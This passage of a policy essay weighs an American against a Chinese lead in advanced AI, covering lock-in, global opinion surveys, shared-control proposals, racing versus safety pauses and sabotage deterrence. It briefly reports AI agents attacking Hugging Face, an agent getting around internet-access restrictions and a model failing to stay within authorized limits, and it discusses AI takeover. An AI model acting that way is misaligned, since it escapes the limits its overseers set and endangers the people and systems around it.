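He also thinks a leading Chinese project would put less effort into preventing an AI takeover, and he can't tell which country's lead would make war more likely. He concludes that an American lead is better, and supports denying China advanced chips while encouraging more people there to work on AI safety and ethics. In the comments on his essay, he says he is fairly confident that an American lead is better by his own values, but quite uncertain how much better.

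### Lock-in

One reader objected that the essay treats the party's present values as permanent, although Chinese leaders have changed their worldview several times in a century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could prevent such changes. This is the problem of lock-in, in which AI makes a state of affairs so durable that later generations cannot undo it.

Past dictatorships ended because the ruler died, his own officials turned on him, the economy collapsed or a foreign army invaded. AI could remove each of these threats. It could follow a ruler's instructions exactly after his death and pass them on to its successors. It could watch his officials and run the economy well enough to prevent a collapse, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage has no foreign army to fear. China's escape from Maoism depended on Mao's death, so it might never have happened under lock-in.

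Good intentions don't make lock-in safe. If Americans in 1789 had built an AI that enforced their new constitution forever as they understood it, slavery would still be legal.

The most serious objection to an American lead is that American democracy might not survive advanced AI either. One of OscarD's readers argued that the Western model of government may disappear wherever the change begins, either because a few people gain all the power or because groups break away to live under their own, sometimes frightening, rules. This reader slightly preferred a future led by the party, despite their family's history with it. In the discussion Tomás B. started, the commenter sanyer said that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would undermine democracy's checks and balances. Another commenter answered that a plot to keep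 the superintelligence from the public would need many researchers to share a terrible secret and trust one another. Sanyer replied that the researchers could be AIs.

OscarD's answer is that a country that might become a dictatorship is better than one that already is. To see when this holds, suppose a free, pluralist future is worth 100 points, rule by the Chinese party 50, and an American dictatorship 40, because it might be more erratic. If p is the chance that American democracy survives, an American lead is worth 100p + 40(1 − p), which is more than 50 whenever p is above one in six. If an American dictatorship were worth nothing, p would have to be above one half. If it were no worse than the Chinese one, any chance at all would be enough. The numbers are invented, but by this reasoning, someone who doubts that American democracy will survive should prefer a Chinese lead only if they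 also think an American dictatorship would be worse than the Chinese one.

The objection is stronger over longer periods. If American democracy had a 99 percent chance of surviving each presidential term, it would have only an even chance of lasting 69 terms, or 276 years. An ordinary dictatorship can fall and let democracy return, but one locked in by AI can't. Over a very long period, even a small yearly risk of permanent dictatorship makes it almost certain, unless people keep reducing that risk.

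### Ideals, leaders and peoples

People on both sides often compare one country's ideals with the other's conduct. A commenter on LessWrong praised America for its founding ideals, its charity and Wikipedia, and condemned China for its prisons. Another commenter, Afterimage, pointed out that this compared the American people's values with the actions of China's leaders. China's admirers do the reverse when they compare the party's promise of "common prosperity" with actual inequality in the United States. Article 35 of China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech. A fair comparison would look at what both countries promise and, separately, at how both treat their critics.

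The comparison should also allow for changes of leader. Afterimage doubted that Donald Trump cared more than Xi about the rest of the world, but thought the best argument for America was that somebody else would replace him within four years. Thane Ruthenis thought that earlier administrations might have stayed roughly democratic out of habit, even with overwhelming power, but that the present one would take advantage of it. Which argument is stronger depends on when AI becomes decisive. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi will be 82 in mid-2035. If AI becomes decisive in 2028, the character of these two men matters enormously, because lock-in could make either one's choices permanent. If it takes until 2040, probably neither will be in office, and how each country chooses its leaders is a better guide.

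Confusing a people with its government is also a mistake. Some commenters described Chinese culture as less compassionate than Western culture. Another commenter, Dea L, countered with a 2011 analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries. The gap between Asia and the West in support for personal autonomy, equality and free expression was no longer statistically significant once Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge.

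In a survey raised under OscarD's essay, researchers asked people whether they would create a system to make people who deserve it suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. The researchers had excluded nearly two-thirds of the original sample, mostly for careless answers, so the difference may not be real. Even if it is, a few hundred engineers, executives and officials would write the AI's instructions in either country, and they are not a random sample of its citizens.

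### How the verdict depends on ethical premises

Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about which future is better. To see how, imagine the world as 100 people, each with a life rated from 0 to 100.

Suppose China gains lasting power and uses it generously. It gives 98 out of 100 people lives worth 80 and imprisons the other two, who demand elections and whose lives are worth 10. The average is 78.6. Now suppose instead that the United States leads and keeps most of the benefits for its own citizens. The four Americans have lives worth 95 and the other 96 have lives worth 70, for an average of 71. Nobody goes to prison for an opinion, and American voters can still replace their government.

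Average welfare is higher in the Chinese future, at 78.6 against 71, so someone who cares only about that average must prefer it. Someone who thinks certain rights may never be traded for other benefits must prefer the American future, because on that view no amount of comfort for 98 people can justify imprisoning the other two.

Someone who values equality could prefer either future. Most people are more equal in the Chinese future, but its worst-off people are much worse off, and the philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society should give priority to its worst-off members.

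The welfare ranking can also change with time. If free debate lets the American-led world correct its mistakes and gain one point every ten years, while the Chinese-led world stays the same, the American average overtakes the Chinese one after 76 years and makes up the accumulated shortfall after about 152. This is a simple version of OscarD's case for pluralism, and it depends on people continuing to learn and American institutions lasting that long.

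I chose numbers that make the premises conflict. If the American future also gave people better lives on average, the first two premises would agree. One of OscarD's readers looked up people's ratings of their own lives in the *World Happiness Report* and found 5.9 out of 10 for China and 6.7 for Taiwan. The American figure is about the same as Taiwan's. But China is still much poorer than either, so the comparison is weak evidence of how its people would feel in a world of plenty.

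Openness to later correction is an attractive premise for anyone unsure which of the other premises is right, because it gives later generations a chance to decide for themselves. It favors the United States as long as American elections work. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live there, and if no other country could challenge American power, everyone else would depend on American voters to correct mistakes that harmed them. Someone who values openness therefore has reason to prefer an American lead that other countries can still check over one that they can't.

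## Asking people who live under neither government

About four in five people live outside both the United States and China. If either country became the custodian of superintelligence, these people would be subject to its decisions, although they never chose it and couldn't remove it. A court can replace a dishonest trustee, but it couldn't replace a state with a decisive strategic advantage. This is the legitimacy objection, and it applies even if the custodian behaves well.

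States have held power in trust for foreigners before. After the First World War, the League of Nations put South Africa in charge of what is now Namibia, under a covenant that included the phrase "sacred trust". Truman later used the same phrase about the atomic bomb. South Africa extended apartheid to the territory. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1971, but South Africa stayed until 1990.

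Defenders of a national custodian can reply that consent is too much to ask. Nobody could organize a world vote on AI in the next few years, and most people never consented to their own government either. The philosopher David Hume made this point in 1748, arguing that people no more consent to a government by staying in the country than a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. If governments can be legitimate without consent, it must be partly because of their results, and a foreign power can produce good results too. For example, billions of people use the American military's GPS satellites for free, and hardly anyone minds that they didn't elect the commanders who run them.

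This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a vote beforehand. But GPS is easy to accept partly because other countries can do without it. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou to avoid depending on the United States. A state with a decisive lead in AI could prevent others from building a substitute, and it would also be the main judge of its own results.

### What the surveys asked

The survey closest to the question is Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. It asked people whether they had a lot of trust, some, not too much or none in each power to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent had at least some trust in the European Union, 37 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China. The interviews took place between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead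 the world in AI anxiety* (2025), so they cover only the start of Trump's second term.

At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, but most Europeans did not. Only 7 percent of Japanese people trusted China. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but at least half of people in each of these countries also trusted the United States, so they weren't simply taking sides. Many people preferred their own government to any big power. IT-Online gives a median of 55 percent for that question, ranging from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece.

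Newer surveys ask for general views of the two countries, and China is ahead in all of them. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's latest results. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports those of Gallup, which questions about 1,000 people per country, according to Financial News (2026). The Democracy Perception Index, from the Alliance of Democracies Foundation in Denmark and the research firm Nira Data, surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*), but its ratings of other countries come from a smaller sample, according to ThePrint.

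| Survey | Dates | People asked | Question | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, on AI | January–April 2025 | 28,333 outside the US | Trust it to regulate AI effectively? | 37% | 27% |
| Pew, general | February–May 2026 | 42,151 in 36 countries | Favorable opinion of it? | 36% | 46% |
| Gallup | 2025 | More than 130 countries | Approve of its leadership? | 31% | 36% |
| Democracy Perception Index | March–April 2026 | 46,600 in 85 countries | Positive minus negative views, from −100 to +100 | −16 | +7 |

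The Pew and Gallup figures are medians. The general Pew figures cover only the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. In 2023, the United States led by 58 percent to 32.

Opinions vary widely between countries. In Pakistan, 90 percent of people have a favorable view of China and 15 percent of the United States, while in Israel the figures are 19 and 81 percent. The United States is viewed more favorably than China in only six of the 36 countries Pew surveyed: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. Three of these, India, Japan and the Philippines, have territorial disputes with China. People in Canada and Mexico, which border the United States, view China more favorably. People often seem warier of whichever great power is closer, though Pakistan borders China and has the most favorable view of it in the survey.

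People abroad also rate the United States higher on how it treats its own citizens than on how it treats other countries. Schulman and colleagues found that a median of 39 percent think the American government respects its people's freedoms, compared with 26 percent for China. The American figure has fallen steeply. In Sweden, for example, it fell from 61 percent in 2021 to 27 percent. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent say the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China. Only 32 percent of people across the 36 countries think the United States considers other countries' interests, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026).

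China's lead doesn't mean people want it in charge. Ray and colleagues found that in 45 percent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each government. Germany did better than either, with a median approval of 48 percent. In the Democracy Perception Index, Europeans rate both countries negatively, with China at −14 and the United States at −35.

The survey question closest to the idea of a custodian comes from Australia, an American ally. The Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026) asked Australians how much they trust various countries "to act responsibly in the world". About 31 percent trusted the United States at least somewhat, only slightly more than trusted China, while 89 percent trusted Japan.

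### What opinion can and cannot show

Few people who answer these surveys know how well OpenAI or DeepSeek controls its models, and many don't know which country is ahead. In June 2026, 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent said the United States was (Pew Research Center, *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI*, 2026). Every serious measurement puts the United States ahead. Polls are not a sound basis for deciding which country is less likely to lose control of AI.

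Answers about AI also reflect people's general feelings about a country. In Turkey, 57 percent of those who like the United States trust it to regulate AI, but only 12 percent of those who dislike it do. These feelings can change quickly. Gallup's median approval of American leadership reached 49 percent in Barack Obama's first year and fell to 30 percent in Trump's first year. A poll taken in 2026 therefore reflects opinions of Trump more than opinions of a country that might hold AI for decades. The interviews for the Democracy Perception Index also took place soon after the war with Iran began.

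Medians have a different problem because they count countries rather than people. India, which prefers the United States, has more people than the next five countries in Pew's survey combined, yet it counts the same as Sri Lanka.

A government's popularity at home is no more reliable a guide. The Democracy Perception Index also surveys people about democracy in their own country, and Chinese people rate theirs far more highly than French people do. According to the index's own report, citizens can give good ratings even where the media aren't free, and outside experts might disagree with those ratings.

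Foreign opinion is better evidence about a state's restraint abroad, because people in other countries have experienced how that state treats them. A Mexican knows little about model weights but may know a good deal about dealing with Washington. Opinion also affects what a custodian could do, since the custodian would need other countries for chips, data centers and military bases. The Democracy Perception Index asked people in 97 countries whether they wanted American bases on their soil, and in 86 of them more people said no than yes. Governments in those countries would probably find it hard to let American AI guard their networks.

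### American conduct abroad

The fall in America's ratings followed changes in policy. In *America Walks Away from Global Democracy*, a September study for the Carnegie Endowment, Carothers (2026) argues that the Trump administration has abandoned a commitment to democracy abroad that presidents of both parties had kept for 50 years. In its first six months, the administration eliminated nearly 90 percent of American democracy aid, which had paid for programs such as election monitoring, independent news and help for courts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to avoid commenting on whether foreign elections were fair. The United States also left the UN Human Rights Council and the UN Democracy Fund, which it had helped found.

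Carothers gives examples of the administration openly taking sides in elections. Before Argentina's 2025 legislative elections, Trump said that a $20 billion currency swap depended on a good result for President Javier Milei. He suggested that Honduras might lose American aid if his preferred candidate lost. He put high tariffs on Brazil over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom a court convicted of plotting a coup. In April 2026 Vice President JD Vance went to Budapest to urge Hungarians to reelect Viktor Orbán, who lost.

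Earlier presidents also interfered, mostly in secret during the Cold War, but Carothers thinks this administration does it more often and more aggressively than any in recent decades. A president who makes a loan depend on an election result could do the same with access to the best AI models, and a country whose banks and hospitals ran on them would have trouble refusing.

The administration could answer that it removed Venezuela's dictator Nicolás Maduro, is putting heavy pressure on Cuba's government and defends free speech in Europe. Carothers isn't convinced, partly because Washington then worked with Delcy Rodríguez, who has no democratic background, and sidelined the opposition leader María Corina Machado. A better defense is that earlier U.S. support for democracy was inconsistent and often unwelcome. Trump's security strategy promises good relations without imposing democracy on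 anyone, and some governments surely prefer that. But that promise is hard to reconcile with telling Argentines what will happen if they vote against Washington's wishes.

The claim that an American lead would protect democracy everywhere therefore depends on American policy changing back. That might happen, since US policy often reverses.

In AI, Washington has mostly treated other countries as customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including allies such as Poland and Portugal, faced limits, while China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Trump dropped the rule that May and agreed to large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy. In September his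 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the AI race harms countries other than the United States and China. American chip controls pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. The essay warns that as the most capable systems stay secret, other governments, including allies, will find it harder to tell how close the leading companies are to AGI. The people of Taiwan could also suffer from a race they had no say in. The essay says Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise wouldn't have, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there.

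### What China offers

China's official proposals on AI are friendlier to outsiders. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposes forming blocs based on ideology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In September 2025 Xi added a broader Global Governance Initiative, whose first principle is the equality of sovereign states.

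Open-weight models may matter more to poorer countries than any of these documents do. A ministry in Kenya that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if Beijing objects. It can't do that with the best American models, which it has to rent.

However, none of these proposals would let foreigners inspect China's most advanced systems or veto their use. Sovereign equality protects governments, so it does not help Uyghurs who object to surveillance. Calling for equal access is also easy for a country that is behind, just as it was easy for the Soviet Union to propose banning atomic bombs when only the United States had them.

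China's behavior doesn't always match its principles either. In 2016, it rejected an international tribunal's ruling for the Philippines in a dispute over the South China Sea. (The United States also rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua.) After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. A country that depended on Chinese AI services could expect similar treatment.

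### Three ways to share control

If most outsiders trust neither government, it makes sense to ask whether several countries could hold advanced AI jointly. Any such plan has to specify who would keep the model's weights and who could veto its use.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The partners would start with a pilot project, bring in the remaining projects later, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Members would gain access to advanced chips. Under a separate treaty, countries could import these chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Belfield thinks a partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or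 by big technology companies. He assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous computing power, and accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker otherwise.

Many of the guarded sites holding the weights would presumably be in the United States, which has most of the computing power, so allies would need a veto that worked in practice. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only with two keys, one British and one American. Engineers could do something similar by encrypting the weights so that unlocking them required keys from several governments.

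The partnership could fail if Washington treated its partners as subordinates. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program for buying Russian air defenses, although Turkey was a partner and Turkish companies made parts of the plane. Whether or not the expulsion was justified, Turkey could not have expelled the United States. A partnership of allies would also leave out most of the world's people. Even if it included the whole European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, it would represent only about one person in seven.

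Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would include China, the main rival, from the start. They argue that a country falling behind in a race for military supremacy has a reason to attack before it is too late. Disarmament helped with nuclear weapons, but here it would sacrifice too many benefits, because the same AI that wins wars could also cure diseases. But a model is computer code, so one country can share it without losing it. If both countries had the best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage from it.

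A promise to share wouldn't be credible, since either country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory with enough money and talent to stay the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

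Each government would have its own version, and neither could veto what the other did with it. So the plan would not protect people in China if their government used its version to watch them. It would also be hard to win support for the plan in Washington. If the American advantage in computing power for running models matches the overall 16 to 1 that ChinaTalk reports, an equal split would mean giving up almost half of America's share and multiplying China's by eight and a half. A secret project could still beat the joint laboratory, because it could start from everything the laboratory had learned. For the rest of the world, two custodians who can check each other are probably better than one, unless they agree to divide the world between them.

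A wider international project would come closest to answering the legitimacy objection. People often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example to follow because each member state has one vote on its council. But CERN publishes its results, which would be a bad policy for a dangerous AI model. Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a closer fit. The American member, Comsat, began with 61 percent of the votes but needed partners with at least another 12.5 percent for important decisions, so it could block them but not make them alone. Its share shrank as more countries joined.

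An AI version of Intelsat could keep the weights at its own sites, perhaps in several countries, with voting rules for their use. But a major power might stay out. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during the Cold War and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks can coexist without much harm, but a rival superintelligence project outside the agreement would restart the race the agreement was supposed to end.

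### Slower, leakier and easier to capture

Critics say shared control would be too slow, and their best example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Its seven members, which include the United States, China and Russia, signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 they put off the start of research to 2034. A shared AI project with delays like that would fall behind any serious competitor within a year. But if there were no competitor, slowness would be an advantage because it would leave more time for testing.

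Sharing also gives more people a chance to steal secrets. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up together. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and used them to start Pakistan's enrichment program. But national projects leak too. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

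Capture by the strongest member is a more serious problem, because it would remove the main benefit of sharing. Suppose a single custodian would approve 20 percent of proposed harmful uses of AI and 90 percent of necessary ones. Suppose also that five countries, each with the same judgment, vote independently. If all five must agree, they almost never approve a harmful use, but they approve only 59 percent of the necessary ones. If three votes are enough, they approve about 6 percent of the harmful uses and 99 percent of the necessary ones, which is better than the single custodian on both counts.

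The numbers are invented, and the improvement depends on each country deciding for itself. If the other four always voted with the strongest member because they needed its chips or its army, the results would return to 20 and 90 percent. A shared project would therefore work best if its members had something the strongest one needed. The Netherlands has such leverage because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but most countries do not.

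## Moving from a comparison of states to a policy of leading

Someone could decide the United States would be the better custodian of advanced AI and still think it shouldn't race. A patient may trust one surgeon more than another without wanting her to operate faster. Comparing states helps to judge who should hold the technology. Racing, which here means building more capable models as fast as possible, also affects how well developers understand their models and how other countries react.

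LawAI, a research institute that works on law and AI, describes the usual reasoning in two steps. The first is that DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that China could at least match the best American models. The second is that the United States must therefore race harder, because otherwise it can't win, and losing would be a disaster. This second step assumes that a country either wins or loses the race.

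Most real decisions only make a lead longer or shorter. Three months of extra testing, for example, would shorten the American lead without ending it. A choice between American and Chinese AI would arise only if a slowdown used up the whole lead, or if the last few months before superintelligence decided the outcome.

A country can also lengthen its lead without developing AI any faster. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centers, and prevent the theft of models. He thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. They may anger Beijing, but they don't require any American company to test its models less.

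### A lead as time for safety

Amodei thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

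His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Those agreements would need to include some way to check that everyone was complying.

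Amodei himself says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, which limits the second step. Buchanan would also use the lead for safety.

One difficulty with using a national lead to slow down is that each company sets its own pace. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. If Anthropic alone stops for two months, it falls behind OpenAI, though both remain well ahead of the Chinese company. American companies can therefore use the national lead only by slowing down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will need the government's support. But President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic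 CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down by more than Amodei allows, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. (ChinaTalk's figure for the two countries' companies was 16 times.) He would cap the computing power that companies use for research but let them keep selling and using AI.

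Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a similar Chinese one. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An American company that had used up its lead by doing safety work could then keep pace with its Chinese rival using less than a third of its own computing power.

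Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies, because it has nine times China's computing power. Suppose China put half of its computing power into research and one American company used the same amount. The United States would have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 17 times as much as China, left for everything else. If three American companies each used that amount, the ratio would be 15.

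Parrack also points out that moving fast causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. China could also eliminate a lead overnight by stealing a model, so time spent on security helps preserve the lead.

His argument is weaker if China pools its chips and American companies don't, an objection he raises himself. By his ratio, four equal Chinese companies working together would have more computing power than the leading American one. Running more copies of a weaker model also can't always match a better one. Kimi K3, which never gained full control of a target in the July hacking tests, might have done no better with nine times as many copies.

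*America First*, a Substack essay, raises another possibility, that an American slowdown would slow China too if Chinese progress depends heavily on imitating American models. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves China about six and a half months, which suggests the effect could be large. But Chinese companies are still behind the American models already on the market, so they would have plenty left to imitate for the first few months of a slowdown. The essay calls the idea speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones.

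### How companies behaved when they had to choose

If a lead is supposed to give companies time to work on safety, it matters whether the companies that have one use it that way. Anthropic's record is mixed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

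Anthropic's defenders can say that this is the margin argument applied to a single company. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful developers will lead the frontier. But a company without a lead is also under the most pressure to cut corners, so the promise stops applying when the public needs it most. The competitor may also be American, so a policy like this could keep Anthropic and OpenAI racing each other even if China were years behind.

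Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting in outside evaluators, which makes its behavior easier to check but doesn't require it to slow down. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and new capabilities help justify a high share price.

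Companies did stop some of their work in 2026. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

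These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for a treaty. However, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because something had gone wrong, and most of their pauses lasted weeks, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two might be needed. The industry as a whole also kept going. Anthropic kept releasing new models, which is consistent with Amodei's plan, since he never proposed halting development. Estimates of the American lead are too rough to show how much a pause of a few weeks would shorten it.

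### If nobody can control the result

Tegmark's objection is more basic. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone can control it. He calls the plan for a coalition of democracies the "entente delusion" and argues that the plan goes against the United States' security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A country gains power from AGI only if AGI does what the country wants, and a race leaves less time to learn how to guarantee that.

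Some people building AI have similar fears. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called for researchers to leave the "default path". Meta still competes at the frontier, so he evidently hasn't concluded that it should stop.

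Supporters of a lead can reply that control may be difficult without being impossible, but the value of a lead depends on how difficult it is. If companies need three extra months of safety work, the present American lead is already long enough. If they need 20 years, no likely lead would be enough, and Tegmark is right that the race can only end badly. A lead makes the most difference if they need a year or two. People who want an American lead for safety's sake are therefore relying on the difficulty falling within a fairly narrow range, though Amodei's estimate does fall within it.

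Another reply is that an American halt would not stop China. If Tegmark is wrong to expect Beijing to hold its companies back, the danger would return once those companies caught up. They would face the same unsolved problem, perhaps with less published research to help them. This is a reason to seek a halt in both countries, but it gives no reason to think that a faster American project would end better.

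### What a rival might do about falling behind

So far the argument has assumed that China would compete without interfering with American AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a rival would interfere. A state that saw another approaching AI dominance would fear either an all-powerful enemy or an AI that nobody controlled. It might start by spying on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to disrupt its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centers.

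Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the threat of sabotage could keep both countries from trying to seize a monopoly. They still want the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own chips. But they oppose an American crash program to build superintelligence, because Beijing would probably notice it and respond.

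There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but AI progress has no obvious point at which a rival must act, so a government could attack too early or wait too long. Companies can also keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data center might delay them by only a few months. But a country that is seven months behind might consider that delay worthwhile.

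Judging from history, sabotage is more likely than open attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to strike back with. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it had produced a bomb, but President Johnson decided against it. China would take a much greater risk by bombing data centers in the United States, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. A cyberattack that ruined a training run would be less risky, especially if nobody could prove who did it.

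The danger grows if a country believes that it must act now or never. The Cairo Review's essay raised this danger for Taiwan, and Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might also attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Japan's leaders made this kind of calculation in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, the navy had enough for perhaps two years, and they chose to fight while they still could. The comparison is worrying because a war in Taiwan could stop production of the chips that American companies depend on.

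But falling behind doesn't always lead to war. The Soviet Union lived with an American nuclear monopoly for four years and built its own bomb instead of attacking. Countries have more reason to wait when they expect to catch up. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is now close enough to believe it can catch up.

This creates a problem for the safety-margin argument. The present lead probably doesn't frighten Beijing into war, but it is too short to allow a year or two of safety work. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be long enough, but China would be much more likely to think it had to act before it was too late. America could reduce the danger by letting China see that it was using the time for safety, or by offering it a share of the benefits. But Beijing would have to believe the offer, and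 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the choice of custodian and the decision to race are related. Suppose a future under American control is worth 1, a loss of control is worth 0, and a future under Chinese control is worth v. For anyone who thinks America would be the better custodian, v is less than 1.

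To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without racing, the United States has a 60 percent chance of leading when AI becomes decisive, and China has a 40 percent chance. The chance of losing control of AI is 10 percent whichever country leads. Racing raises the chance of an American lead to 80 percent and the chance of losing control to 20 percent.

- Without racing, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v.
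- With racing, it is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v.

Racing is better only if 0.64 + 0.16v is greater than 0.54 + 0.36v, which requires v to be below 0.5. Someone who thinks Chinese control would be 30 percent as good as American control should therefore support racing, but someone who puts it at 60 percent should oppose racing, even though they also prefer American control.

The result depends heavily on how much danger racing adds. The table changes that one number and leaves the others alone.

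| Chance of losing control if America races | Racing is better only if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% (no added danger) | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.09 |

Being the better custodian is enough to justify a race only in the 10 percent row, where racing adds no danger and anyone who prefers America at all should want it to race. Above 32.5 percent, racing is the worse choice even for someone who thinks Chinese control would be worthless. It could then appeal only to people who think living under the Chinese government would be worse than losing control of AI altogether.

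The model leaves out war. If racing also brought a 5 percent chance of a war that destroyed everything of value, the limit on v would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33. The model also assumes that American control is equally good however America achieves it. If haste weakened oversight by the courts and Congress enough to reduce the value of American control from 1 to 0.9, the limit would fall to 0.18.

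Other omissions could favor racing. If Chinese companies were more likely than American ones to lose control, an American lead would also make the world safer. If the risk were always 10 percentage points higher when China leads, the limit would rise slightly, to about 0.56. The model also leaves out parity and a shared project, and it treats racing as a yes-or-no decision. Chip controls might raise the chance of an American lead while adding less danger than racing, which would make them the better choice for almost anyone who wants that lead.

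The calculation shows where two people who agree about China might still disagree. An official who wants to race and a researcher who wants to slow down may both put v at 0.4 and differ only over whether racing raises the chance of losing control to 15 percent or to 25 percent. The calculation can't settle the question, because nobody knows the real probabilities.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

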